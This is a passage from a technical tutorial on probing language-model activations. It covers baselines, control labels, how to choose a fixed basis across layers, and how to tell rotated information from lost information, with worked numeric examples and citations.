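Separability rose towards the final layers, with alternating rises and dips in the Mistral and Gemma models. Width can't explain this trend, because it is constant within a model. Saglam and colleagues suggest that the dips come from the type of attention. Some Gemma layers attend only to nearby tokens, and Mistral uses grouped-query attention, in which several heads share keys and values. But Llama 3.1 also uses grouped-query attention, so this can't fully explain Mistral's dips.

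To test whether technical vocabulary made the fields separable, Saglam and colleagues masked words that are rare in general English. At a threshold of 10%, computer science and electrical engineering were no longer separable, although this removed only one word, "Markovity", from the paper's example abstract. Most other pairs remained highly separable up to thresholds of 50% to 60%. They conclude that topic information doesn't depend on a small set of keywords. But they acknowledge that frequency in general English is a poor way to identify words such as "genome", which are common in one field and absent from others. Training a word-count classifier on the same masked abstracts would show how well the remaining words alone predict the field.

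Saglam and colleagues say in their paper's abstract that semantic information lies in low-dimensional subspaces, but their SVD analysis doesn't test this. They decomposed each field's activations separately and found that fewer than 10% of the possible components often explained 90% of the variance. Those components describe variation among abstracts within a field, such as physics, rather than differences between fields. The classifiers don't test the claim either, because they used the full activations. One could test it by decomposing the activations of all fields together, training a probe on the first k components, and evaluating it on held-out abstracts.

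### Baselines for a chosen subspace

When a probe on a chosen subspace scores well, several baselines help to explain why.

| Baseline | What a similar score would mean |
|---|---|
| Random subspaces of the same rank | Almost any k directions would do |
| The discarded complement | The category is also readable outside the subspace |
| The full activation | The projection lost little that this probe can use |
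| An untrained copy of the model | Training did not produce the separation |
| Word counts | The words alone reveal the category |
| Control labels | The probe can learn arbitrary labels on these items |

On average, a random k-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space keeps k/d of the squared distance between two category means. If activations spread equally in all directions, means 20 standard deviations apart in 4096 dimensions are about 1 standard deviation apart in a random ten-dimensional subspace, and accuracy falls from nearly 100% to about 69%. Real activations spread unequally, which can raise this baseline. If they varied along only five directions, almost any ten-dimensional subspace would preserve all the information. A single random subspace can also score unusually high by chance, so a study should report the range over many.

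*Beyond Accuracy* repeats its comparison with random and high-variance directions at eight ranks from 1 to 100. A stricter control also matches the eigenvalues, as in the test by Acharya and colleagues. Angles between subspaces need a random baseline too. In *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025), the angle between random low-rank subspaces of a space with about 4000 dimensions averaged 88.7 degrees, so subspaces nearly 90 degrees apart are no further apart than unrelated ones.

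The directions outside a subspace can contain more information about a category than the subspace does. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) compared methods that measure how much languages share representations. In Qwen3-8B, two principal components held 98% of the variance at the layer where one of these measures peaked, but probes showed that information about a text's language lay largely in the remaining directions. A measure that kept 98% of the variance therefore greatly overstated how much the languages shared.

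A probe on the complement must be refitted, and because the complement has d − k coordinates, this probe can overfit much more than one on the subspace when there are few items. Probing the next k components, or a random k-dimensional part of the complement, gives both probes the same number of coordinates. A probe on the full activation can also overfit when there are few training items and score below one at rank 10, although its score is often treated as the upper limit.

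An untrained model assigns random vectors to tokens and passes them through layers with random weights. Its activations still reflect which words occur in the text, so a probe can learn from them. Hernandez and Andreas found considerably lower probe accuracy on an untrained BERT than on the trained one. At layer 1, the part-of-speech probe needed 14 dimensions on the untrained model and 5 on the trained one.

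### How much the words give away

A text classifier that never sees the activations is often a stronger baseline than an untrained model. The usual choice is logistic regression on word counts or on TF-IDF features, which are word counts weighted to give less importance to words common to many texts. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026) sorts questions into six levels of cognitive demand. TF-IDF features scored 73% on this task, where chance is 16.7%, so a probe could beat chance by more than 50 points and still detect nothing beyond vocabulary. In the comparison on ten emotions, TF-IDF scored 54.6% and a probe on the model's initial token vectors scored 54.5%. The probe that scored 63.6% therefore beat these baselines by about 9 points and chance by about 54.

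Word frequencies alone are nearly enough to identify some categories. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports an AUROC between 0.90 and 0.98 for TF-IDF on toxic texts and jailbreak attempts. On sentiment, TF-IDF scored 0.83, compared with 0.97 for a method that uses activations, probably because word counts misrepresent phrases such as "not bad". An average over categories can hide such differences. In *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026), which classifies the steps in a model's written reasoning, probes beat the text classifiers overall, but not for steps that break a problem into parts, which tend to use stock phrases.

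The text classifier needs the same training items as the probe. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, the TF-IDF score for toxicity fell from 0.904 with about 5000 labelled texts to 0.836 with 500, so a baseline trained on too few texts can make the activations look better than they are.

A harder test uses items whose wording suggests the wrong category. *Structured but Silent* (2026) probes which capabilities a request requires, and counts a prediction as correct only if it is right on all three aspects studied.

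| Test requests | Probe on Llama 3.1 8B | Word counts | Short word sequences | Sentence embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.0% | 83.3% | 86.0% | 84.1% |
| Misleading wording | 60.5% | 38.6% | 35.9% | 37.3% |

The probe's lead over the best text baseline grows from 8 to 22 points. This is good evidence that the activations contain information beyond surface wording, but the probe's own 34-point drop suggests that it relies on wording too.

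The result of a baseline can sometimes be known without running it. Saglam and colleagues found that a model's activations for questions were linearly separable from its activations for the same questions with an added sentence asking for step-by-step reasoning. A word counter would also separate these two groups perfectly, as it would with the fixed prefixes that Li and colleagues used.

### Control labels

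A probe may also succeed by memorising, which Hewitt and Liang measure with control tasks. For part of speech, they assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 tags at random and gave every occurrence of the word that tag. Because the tags are random, a probe can learn them only by identifying each word and memorising its tag. They define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

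| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real task | Control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| Neural network, 1000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All four probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the large network can memorise arbitrary labels nearly as well as it can classify. Limiting the rank or the number of hidden units reduced memorisation with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, a common regularisation method, did not reliably reduce it. Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. ELMo's second layer had slightly lower accuracy (96.6%) than the first but higher selectivity (31.4), perhaps because the first layer makes it easier to identify the word. Ferreira and colleagues recommend plotting accuracy and selectivity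 for a range of probe sizes. If selectivity falls as accuracy rises, the larger probes may be fitting arbitrary labels.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that these controls always give a word such as "love" the same tag, although it can be a noun or a verb in real text. The best strategy for the control task is therefore pure memorisation. As a result, the control measures how easily a probe can identify words, which need not match how easily it could overfit the real task.

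*Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a case where selectivity is misleading. Its method learns a prompt that makes the language model itself output the tag, without a separate classifier. The method scored 74.5% on the control task, 19.8 points below its score on the real task, which made it look like the least selective method in the comparison. Other tests in the paper suggested the opposite. A pretrained model may be good at learning arbitrary assignments, in which case the control score doesn't isolate what a probe contributes.

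*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) offers a measure that doesn't require tuning the probe for selectivity. It counts the bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. In one version, the sender and receiver both train a probe on the labels sent so far and use its predictions to compress the next batch. Arbitrary labels take many bits to send because the probe needs many examples before it predicts them well, even if its final accuracy is high.

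Word-level control labels are often uninformative in a study of animals and tools. If the test words don't occur in the training set, a probe of any size predicts their random labels only at chance, so selectivity is just accuracy minus chance. The control is useful when the same words appear in both sets, for example in different sentences, but holding out whole words protects better against memorisation.

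Researchers can also base control labels on other features that might predict the category. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether inserting an activation from a model's written reasoning into another run leads to the correct answer. Activations from earlier positions succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control gives all activations at a position the same random label, which a probe can learn only from position. Another shuffles the real labels within each position. All 50 probes at the main layers had a higher AUROC with the real labels than with these shuffled ones, by an average of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so they detected more than position. With several prompt templates, a researcher can likewise shuffle the animal and tool labels within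 each template.

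## Choosing one basis for several layers

To follow a category from layer to layer, a researcher needs coordinates that refer to the same directions at each layer. A separate SVD at every layer doesn't provide them, because component 3 at layer 10 and component 3 at layer 11 may be different directions.

### Why separate decompositions don't line up

Singular vectors have arbitrary signs. Replacing v with −v and negating the matching column of U gives an equally valid decomposition, and the software's choice between them is unrelated to the categories. *SVD-ViT* (2026), which feeds singular vectors into an image model, notes that randomised algorithms and rounding errors can change this choice. *A Consistently Oriented Basis for Eigenanalysis* (2019) describes how a coordinate keeps flipping sign in data that evolve over time, even if its size stays the same. Suppose the rule "animal if coordinate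 3 is positive" labels 95% of items correctly at layer 10. If the vector is reversed at layer 11, the same rule labels only 5% correctly there, and accuracy this far below chance is the typical symptom of a flip.

A sign convention prevents this. A researcher can make the largest entry of each vector positive, or use a procedure that Bro and colleagues published in 2008. *A particle-based variational approach to Bayesian Non-negative Matrix Factorization* (2018) suggests that procedure for comparing decompositions of different data sets.

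Even with a sign convention, components can change order between layers because they are ranked by variance. Suppose that at layer 10, prompt format has a variance of 5 along one direction and subject has a variance of 4 along a perpendicular one. If subject's variance rises to 6 at layer 11 while format's stays at 5, subject moves from component 2 to component 1, although neither direction has changed. A plot of component 1 against depth would then show format at layer 10 and subject at layer 11.

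Components with equal or nearly equal singular values can also mix. With 200 items and true variances of 1.1 and 1.0 along two independent directions, a chance covariance of typical size (0.07) rotates both components by about 28 degrees. With variances of 10 and 1, the rotation is between 1 and 2 degrees.

None of this affects a probe refitted at each layer on all k coordinates, provided its penalty treats all directions alike. Separate bases are therefore good enough for testing whether a category lies among each layer's own main directions, or for a quick look at single layers. *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) fits a separate PCA at each of four layers, but uses the components only for plots.

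In *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation*, Marques, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) describe software that shows how uses of a word such as "current" separate by subject. They warn that comparing plots of two layers can mislead, because points may seem to move only because the axes have turned. Their software therefore fits one PCA to both layers together, although this shows each layer less clearly than a separate PCA would. It calculates the separation scores from the full activations, so they don't depend on the plot.

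### Four fixed bases

The table lists four ways to obtain a fixed basis. Even with a fixed basis, the model may represent a category along different vectors at different layers, which the next section covers.

| Basis | How to obtain it | Layers it favours | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference layer | Principal components of one layer | That layer and others that resemble it | How much of this layer's arrangement is present at other layers? |
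| Pooled | Principal components of all layers' activations, stacked as rows | Layers with long activations, and large groups of similar layers | Does the category separate along the main directions of the whole model? |
| Unembedding | Leading right singular vectors of the unembedding matrix | The last layers | When does the category appear in directions that strongly affect the next-token scores? |
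| Random | k random vectors from a fixed seed | None by design | How does separation change with depth in directions chosen without looking at the data? |

### A basis from one reference layer

The researcher computes the principal components at the reference layer from the training items, then projects the centred activations of every layer onto them. Using the last layer as the reference shows at which layer the final arrangement of the items appears, but a category may be readable in much earlier layers.

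Suppose animals and tools differ along a direction u at layer 10 and along a perpendicular direction w at the final layer. The final-layer basis contains w but not u, so a probe in this basis scores at chance at layer 10, where a probe on the full activation would succeed. The accuracy of the probe in the final-layer basis rises only once the categories differ along w.

There is evidence that real categories can behave similarly. Marques and colleagues cite work by Scott and colleagues (2026) on three language models, in which the two senses of an ambiguous word were furthest apart in the middle layers. The senses converged again by the final layers, even though the model's predictions for them kept diverging. A final-layer basis could easily miss the difference in the middle layers.

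The last layer also reflects the word the model is about to produce. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026), a study of arithmetic, leaves out the final layers because the last token's activation there should mostly align with the answer's unembedding direction. If a set of physics and biology questions has yes-or-no answers, the main component at the last layer may well separate "yes" from "no" instead of physics from biology.

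*Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) represents the model's computation for one input as a linear map, and projects the two leading singular vectors at each layer onto those of the last layer. When the leading vectors of Llama 3.2 3B are converted into words, they make no sense until the later layers, and the word "only" first appears at layer 19 of 28. This helps identify where output-like directions appear, but it is weak evidence that earlier layers lack the information, since they may hold it in directions that this conversion doesn't reveal.

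Using a middle layer as the reference can also be risky, because a single direction may dominate its variance. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports that in Pythia-160M the first component holds 5% of the variance at the embedding, 21% after layer 1, 93% after layer 3 and 45% after layer 10. A one-dimensional basis from layer 3 would therefore capture almost all of that layer's variance, while one from the embedding would miss 95% of the variance there. Repeating the analysis with two or three reference layers shows how much the conclusion depends on the choice. Choosing the reference by its probe score causes selection leakage, which a later section covers.

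### Pooling and the layers with long activations

To pool the layers, a researcher stacks the activations of all L layers as rows of one matrix, subtracts the average row and takes the SVD. With the same items at every layer, the covariance of the pooled matrix is

Σ(pooled) = (1/L) Σₗ Cₗ + (1/L) Σₗ (μₗ − μ)(μₗ − μ)ᵀ

where the sums run over the layers, Cₗ is the covariance of the activations at layer l, μₗ is their mean and μ is the overall mean. The first term describes how items differ within layers, and the second describes the offsets between layers.

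Covariance grows with the square of activation length, so if the activations at one layer are five times as long as at another, but otherwise arranged in the same way, they contribute 25 times as much to the pooled covariance. Suppose the first layer has variances of 25, 10, 5 and 2 along four directions, and the second has a variance of 1 along a fifth, where animals and tools differ. A pooled basis of rank 4 contains the first four directions and omits the fifth. The probe then fails to separate animals from tools at the second layer, even though that difference is the layer's main source of variation.

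*Intrinsic Structure* (2026) reports that the length of activations increases with depth by a factor of 4.3 in GPT-2 small, 4.4 in Qwen3-8B-Base and 1.5 in Gemma-2-2B. Over the five layers in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, the factors are 3.1 for GPT-J, 3.7 for Pythia and 8.8 for Llama, which is a factor of 77 in squared length. However, these lengths include the layer's mean, while a layer's contribution to the first term depends only on the spread around the mean. The researcher should therefore calculate each layer's radius, the root-mean-square distance of its activations from their mean.

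### Centring and rescaling each layer

The offsets are a separate problem because they can take up the leading directions of the basis. They contain no information about categories, since every item at a layer has the same offset. The means of L layers can differ along up to L − 1 directions, so the means of 32 layers can differ along 31, enough to fill a basis of 30 components.

An example with two layers and three perpendicular directions shows the effect of each remedy. At the early layer, animals lie at +1 and tools at −1 along direction a. At the late layer, they lie at +5 and −5 along direction b, and all items are shifted by 20 along direction c. The two categories are equally common. The table shows how the pooled variance is divided.

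| Treatment before the SVD | Early category direction (a) | Late category direction (b) | Offset (c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared mean | 0.4% | 11.1% | 88.5% |
| Each layer centred | 3.8% | 96.2% | 0% |
| Each layer centred and divided by its radius | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Each activation scaled to length 1, then one shared mean | 65.4% | 3.8% | 30.8% |

With one shared mean, a rank-1 basis separates the layers but not the categories, so a probe scores at chance at both layers. Centring each layer removes the offset between them, but the basis then separates the categories only at the late layer, because that layer has 25 times the variance. Also dividing each layer by its radius gives the two layers equal weight. Scaling each activation to length 1 instead gives the early layer more weight. The late activations are long mainly because of the offset, so this scaling also shrinks the difference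 between their categories. Centring each layer before scaling would avoid the problem.

Dividing by the radius can cause problems at a layer where the items hardly differ. For example, if every prompt ends in a question mark and the model adds no position information at the embedding, the last token's activation there is the same for all items, so the radius is zero and the division fails. A layer with a very small radius should also stay out of the fit, because dividing would give its tiny differences as much weight as the larger differences at other layers.

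Per-layer centring is also wrong for some questions. *When Does Depth Help?* (2026) measures how far items move between layers in tabular models, using up to ten pooled components and one joint mean. Centring each layer separately would remove the offsets between layers, which are part of that movement. But the measure also counts growth in activation length as movement. If an activation's length doubles from 1 to 2 and again from 2 to 4 without a change of direction, the second step accounts for two thirds of the measured movement.

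In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) recorded 64 activations per text in Llama 3.1 8B, two at each layer. They fitted one PCA to the pooled activations, using a shared mean and no rescaling, and kept two components. This suits their aim of plotting an activation's path through the model, but it would work poorly for a probe. Activation norms grow with depth, so early-layer activations with small norms all land close to the projection of the zero vector, whatever the text is about.

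The same approach works for groups other than layers. *DecodeShare* (2026) looks for directions that several tasks share. It centres the activations of each task separately, pools them and runs one PCA, which avoids matching up separate bases for each task. It then measures how much each task's activations vary along each component.

### What a pooled percentage hides

*The Depth Flow of Token Representations Is Nonlinear* (Quemy, 2026) uses the most careful of these designs to follow activations through the 13 states of Pythia-160M (the embedding and 12 layers). Each row is an average over the positions that precede a given token. Quemy centred each layer, divided it by its radius, fitted one PCA to a sample of 8000 tokens across all layers, and kept 16 components. Quemy then projected the original activations onto this basis, so the rescaling affected only the choice of directions.

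The 16 components capture 82.7% of the pooled variance, but only 12% of the variance at layer 0, 79% in the middle of the network and 52% at the output. The pooled figure is higher than all three, so it is a poor guide to how well the basis represents any one layer. Weighting the layers equally doesn't guarantee equal coverage, because a group of layers that vary along similar directions can influence the basis more than a layer that differs from them.

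The figure at layer 0 may also be low because the layer's variation is spread over so many directions that no set of 16 could capture much of it. To distinguish the two explanations, a researcher can compare the share captured by the pooled basis with the share captured by the layer's own first 16 components. If those components capture 15%, a pooled share of 12% is close to the maximum. If they capture 60%, the pooled basis misses most of what 16 directions could capture.

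A fixed low-rank basis can also distort how layers appear to transform activations. In the 16 coordinates, a quadratic formula predicted each layer's change better than a linear one at all 12 steps. Quemy then simulated changes that were linear in the full space, apart from a constant, and projected them onto the same basis. The quadratic formula again predicted better at all 12 steps, with 88% of the original margin. Most of the apparent curvature therefore came from the reduction to 16 coordinates and the shape of the data.

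*Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems* combines the activations of all tokens at all layers from 200 prompts per task, scales each to length 1 and subtracts one shared mean. The 30 components that hold 40% to 90% of the variance therefore reflect differences between layers and between tokens, as well as anything related to the task.

Each prompt in this study contains five solved examples, such as pairs of antonyms. For each layer and component, the researchers use a regression to predict the answer word's coordinate from the coordinates of the query word and the separator between the two words. The three best R² values (the share of variance that the prediction explains) average between 0.65 and 0.99, depending on the model and task, compared with 0.01 to 0.02 after shuffling the answers. Offsets between layers can't explain the high R² values,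 because each regression uses a single layer and has its own constant.

The fixed basis also lets us follow one component through the model. Component 9 of GPT-NeoX-20B has a high R² at many layers, which would mean little if each layer had its own component 9. The researchers suggest that such components encode the concept "antonym". They may instead track position in the prompt, which would also produce a high R² because the query, separator and answer of one example are close together. Shuffling answers only among examples at the same position would test this. The researchers attribute the low R² at early layers to the model gradually building the subspace, but the pooled basis may also represent those layers poorly.

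Pooling can also hide differences. tailcalled (2024) stacked the activations of all layers for one text in *Each Llama3-8b text uses a different "random" subspace of the activation space*, with no mention of centring or rescaling. tailcalled then found the smallest number of singular vectors that let the model predict the text as well as before. For one text, this number was 1886 out of 4096. The subspaces for different texts overlapped about as much as random ones. One explanation tailcalled gives is that directions may have different meanings at different layers, in which case pooling the layers makes little sense. Differences in vector length between layers could add to the problem by causing late-layer directions to rank first.

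### Layers and loop steps

A recurrent-depth transformer runs some of its layers several times before it produces a token, so a fixed basis has to cover loop steps as well as layers. In *Two-Scale Latent Dynamics for Recurrent-Depth Transformers*, Pappone, Crisostomi and Rodolà (2025) trained a 12-layer model that loops layer 4, then layers 5 and 6 together, then layer 7. They fitted one PCA to a sequence's activations from all layers and loop steps and plotted two components. The activations move in tight arcs within a loop and make larger jumps between blocks.

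The shared basis makes movements within loops and between blocks comparable, but only for one sequence, because Pappone and colleagues refit the PCA for each. To study animals and tools, a researcher would have to fit the basis once on training sequences and apply it to the rest. The large jumps between blocks also influence which directions the PCA keeps, so loop steps could look small because much of their movement lies outside the plane. Pappone and colleagues therefore also measured distances in the full space, which are better evidence than the plot. They divided the distance from the end of one loop to the start of the next by the average size of a loop step, and the ratio was well above 1.

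The number of loop steps also affects the fit. If one block runs 20 times and another layer runs once, the looped block supplies 20 times as many rows. Weighting each of the looped block's rows by 1/20 gives the block and the layer equal total weight. To study changes within the loop, a researcher can subtract each item's average over the steps and fit the basis to the loop states alone. This keeps the directions in which the loop changes an activation and removes whatever stays constant, which may include the category itself.

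### Unembedding directions

A basis taken from the unembedding matrix is computed without activations, so offsets and layers with long activation vectors can't influence it. It still favours the last layers, since the model applies the matrix only after the final one. If a category first separates in this basis at layer 25, it then lies along directions that strongly affect the next-token scores, but it may have been readable along other directions much earlier.

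*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) estimates how well a model would predict text if it stopped partway. For most layers, it passes the activations through the model's last transformer block before applying the final normalisation and the unembedding. A test that projects intermediate activations directly onto the unembedding directions skips that block, so a low score can mean that the block has not yet moved the category into those directions.

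The unembedding also changes how prominent a category is, because it amplifies some directions more than others. Houghton and colleagues measured the same tokens before and after the unembedding and found that grammatical class accounted for a larger share of the structure afterwards. They comment that a hidden layer is meaningful only relative to what uses its output.

### A random projection with a fixed seed

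A random basis can't favour the tested categories, because the researcher draws it without looking at any data. *Relational Rank Geometry in Transformers* (Kobrosly, 2026) multiplies activations by a d × 64 matrix whose entries are independent normal numbers, divided by √64 so that squared distances stay the same on average. For a single pair of activations, the squared distance typically changes by about 18%. The columns are only approximately perpendicular, but a researcher can orthogonalise them if necessary.

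Kobrosly kept the seed and the number of columns fixed for all main comparisons in Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. The models have different widths, so each needs its own matrix. Coordinates are therefore comparable between layers of one model, but not between models.

Kobrosly uses the sign of a determinant to test whether tokens that belong to one relation have a consistent orientation. The calculation follows a further SVD for each prompt and layer, which brings back the arbitrary signs. These don't affect the result, because reversing a singular vector reverses the sign of every determinant of that size in the prompt, and the statistic measures only how well those signs agree. Mixing among the kept vectors is harmless for the same reason. A study can therefore use a statistic that ignores these ambiguities instead of removing them.

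For relations among three tokens, the signs were more consistent in real groups than in scrambled ones, by 0.64 bits of entropy in the 8B model, 0.31 in the 70B model and 0.11 in the 405B model. All of the paper's tables use one projection. Kobrosly checked other seeds and dimensions but reported those results only in the replication files.

Using a random basis lowers accuracy. The projection preserves distances on average but not separability, because it also compresses the noise from all d coordinates into a few. In the earlier example with d = 4096, accuracy was about 69% in ten random dimensions, and it would be about 89% in 64. A weak category could become undetectable. The researcher should use the same matrix at every layer, then repeat the whole analysis with perhaps 20 seeds and report the range at each layer. If a peak at layer 14 appears with only a few seeds, it is probably due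 to the choice of projection.

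## Telling lost information from rotated information

Suppose a researcher projects activations from layers 10 and 20 onto the same basis, and animals and tools separate well at layer 10 but poorly at layer 20. By layer 20, the model may have lost the distinction, rotated it into directions outside the basis, or added variance inside the basis that obscures it. Accuracy in the basis falls in all three cases, so the researcher needs other measurements to tell them apart.

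### An axis that turns out of the basis

In a simple example, two equally common categories have means 4 noise standard deviations apart, with equal noise in every direction. The best linear rule labels Φ(4/2) = 97.7% of items correctly, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The basis is a single direction, parallel to the line between the means at the reference layer. At later layers the means stay equally far apart, but the line between them turns by an angle θ, so their separation along the basis direction is 4 cos θ. A probe refitted in the basis then scores Φ(2|cos θ|), and a frozen probe from the reference layer scores Φ(2 cos θ).

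| Angle | Squared difference left in the basis | Refitted, full activation | Refitted, fixed basis | Frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 100% | 97.7% | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| 30° | 75% | 97.7% | 95.8% | 95.8% |
| 60° | 25% | 97.7% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 80° | 3% | 97.7% | 63.6% | 63.6% |
| 90° | 0% | 97.7% | 50% | 50% |
| 120° | 25% | 97.7% | 84.1% | 15.9% |
| 180° | 100% | 97.7% | 97.7% | 2.3% |

Turning the axis by 30 degrees lowers accuracy by about 2 points, while turning it from 60 to 90 degrees lowers accuracy by 34. An axis turning through 180 degrees produces a curve that falls to chance and then recovers, so a curve with this shape doesn't have to mean that the model lost the category and computed it again.

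But the angle alone doesn't determine the accuracy. Layers add to the residual stream, so they can turn the line between the means without removing the original difference. If later layers add a difference of 7 in a perpendicular direction and leave the original difference of 4 in place, the line turns by 60 degrees, but a probe in the basis still scores 97.7%. Accuracy falls to 84% only if the component along the basis shrinks to 2. A study that reports an angle should therefore also report the distance between the means, in units of the noise.

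New variance can lower accuracy even when the category axis has not rotated. Suppose the means stay fixed, but prompt format adds a variance of 16 along a direction at 45 degrees to the category axis. The variance in the basis rises from 1 to 9, and accuracy there falls to Φ(2/3) = 75%. A probe refitted on the full activation can use the direction perpendicular to the category axis to subtract most of the format's effect, and it reaches 93% accuracy. If the new variance lies along the category axis instead, the variance there rises to 17 and no linear probe can subtract it, so accuracy falls to Φ(2/√17) = 69% in both the basis and the full space.

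### Captured energy and principal angles

Captured energy measures how much of a layer lies in the basis. If Xₗ is the activation matrix at layer l after subtracting its own average row, and V holds the k basis directions as columns, then

captured energy = ‖XₗV‖² / ‖Xₗ‖²

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. It is a share because the raw length inside the basis mostly follows the length of the activations. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) measures a model's activations along a trait direction and reports that the average projection rises from 0.23 at layer 1 to 156.2 at layer 27. As a fraction of the average activation length, it is 0.19 at layer 8 and 0.42 at both layer 16 and layer 24, so the signal levels off where the raw numbers suggest steady growth.

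Most of a layer's energy has nothing to do with the tested category, so the researcher should also compute the share for the difference between the category means, δ:

captured difference = ‖Vᵀδ‖² / ‖δ‖²

In the example, this share equals cos² θ, the second column of the table. Noise in the category means makes the measured share too low. With d = 4096 and 200 items per category, noise adds about 41 to the true squared distance of 16, so the measured share at 0 degrees is 28% instead of 100%. The split-half method that Houghton and colleagues used for category means corrects both squared lengths.

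Principal angles compare two subspaces, such as the leading components of two layers. If the columns of Q_A and Q_B are orthonormal bases, the angles are

θᵢ = arccos(σᵢ)

where σᵢ are the singular values of Q_AᵀQ_B. They don't depend on the signs or order of the basis vectors. But small angles between two layers' main subspaces don't show that a category kept its direction, since it may have turned within the subspace or may lie outside both.

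The angle expected by chance between two subspaces depends on their rank. For random subspaces with p and q dimensions in a d-dimensional space, the average squared cosine of the principal angles is max(p, q)/d. When d is 4096, that corresponds to about 87 degrees for two ten-dimensional subspaces but only about 60 degrees for two with 1000 dimensions.

### Frozen and refitted probes

A refitted probe tests whether a linear rule can read the category at a layer, and a frozen probe tests whether the rule from another layer still works. The difference between their scores measures how much the rule has changed between the layers. For this comparison, both probes should use either the full activation or the same basis.

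A frozen probe can also fail because of an offset. If every activation moves by 10 noise standard deviations along the probe's direction, the probe assigns nearly all items to one category and its accuracy is about 50%. Its AUROC stays the same because the ranking of the items hasn't changed. Centring each layer with its own training mean removes the problem. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) uses a stricter test between models. It applies a base model's probe to that model's distilled successors without updating the standardisation, and uses a probe refitted to each successor as the ceiling. The title reports successful transfer, which is compatible with a real rotation because, as in the example, a 30-degree turn reduces a probe's performance only slightly.

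*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) trains probes to predict how much a model prefers an option, then applies the probe from each layer to every other layer. Probe directions from layers 29 to 59 have cosines of at least 0.5 with one another, and these probes predict well at each other's layers. Directions from layers 2 to 17 are almost perpendicular to the later ones, and probes transfer poorly between the two groups. This pattern could come from a single preference direction that rotates between the early and late layers, but the early probes may also rely on something else that predicts preferences, such as the wording of the options.

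The amount of rotation can differ between token positions. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. It measures probe performance in d′, the distance between two categories in noise standard deviations. For judgments about authorship, transferring a probe between the two versions lowered d′ by at most 0.15 on average at the tokens of the text itself. At the last token of the prompt, it lowered d′ by 0.7 to 1.9 in the upper third of the network. In the example, where d′ is 4, a loss of 1.9 would lower accuracy from 97.7% to 85%. Refitted probes could still decode the information at that token, so much of the loss came from a change in how the information must be read out. But in four of the six model families, refitted probes also performed worse after post-training on at least one set of texts,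 which suggests that some of the information had become harder to decode.

A frozen probe's failure is therefore weak evidence by itself that information was lost. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) makes this point about a probe whose accuracy fell from 21–29% to about 12% when the researchers removed the numbering from otherwise identical text.

Even a refitted linear probe may fail at one layer and work again at a later one. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) fits a separate linear probe at every layer to identify the current token. Performance is high in the earliest layers, worst around the middle of the network, and partly recovers later. In a model that reads from left to right, later layers can't get the token's identity from later positions, and earlier positions contain at most a guess. The middle layers must therefore have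 kept much of the information in a form the linear probe read poorly.

### Aligning layers and comparing their arrangement

If a layer is a rotated copy of another, undoing the rotation should make a frozen probe work again. Orthogonal Procrustes alignment finds the best rotation or reflection. To apply a layer-10 probe at layer 20, let X hold the centred activations at layer 20 and Y those at layer 10, with the same items in the same rows. The method looks for the orthogonal matrix R that minimises ‖XR − Y‖². The solution comes from one more SVD:

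XᵀY = UΣVᵀ, R = UVᵀ

The researcher fits R on training items, multiplies the test items' layer-20 activations by it, and applies the layer-10 probe to the result. R should act on the full activations, or on enough components of each layer to include the category. If it acts only on the k coordinates of the fixed basis, it can't recover a difference that has moved outside them.

Testing R on new items is essential. With 60 items and 4096 coordinates of independent noise, the best rotation aligns two unrelated matrices almost perfectly, because random points in so many dimensions are all about equally far apart. Reducing each layer to far fewer components than items limits this overfitting.

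Centred kernel alignment (CKA) instead compares the arrangement of the items without searching for a rotation. For centred matrices with the same items in the same rows, its linear version is

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

CKA ranges from 0 to 1 and doesn't change when a layer is rotated or all its activations are multiplied by a constant. A high CKA together with a failed frozen probe therefore suggests rotation. Like Procrustes, CKA needs many items, because for N items with d coordinates of independent noise it is about d/(d + N), or 0.99 for 60 items and 4096 coordinates. A corrected version leaves out the terms that pair an item with itself, as Chun and colleagues do for the participation ratio.

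CKA also gives the most weight to directions with high variance. If a nuisance direction accounts for 99% of the variance and the category direction accounts for 1%, deleting the category direction leaves CKA above 0.9999. A high CKA can therefore show that most of the arrangement has survived, but not that a particular category has.

Hegazy, Alanwar and Elhoushi (2026), in *Gated Recurrent Transformers*, used CKA to compare loop steps in a model that runs the same five layers six times. The states before the loop and after step 1 had a CKA of 0.996. Both were much less similar to the later steps (about 0.33 to 0.65), which closely resembled one another (at least 0.907). Because CKA ignores rotation, the drop after step 1 means that the tokens' arrangement itself changed. However, the model's prediction loss fell most during step 1, from 5.29 to 3.77, when CKA was close to 1. Directions that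 contribute little to CKA can evidently still matter to the output.

### Reading the results together

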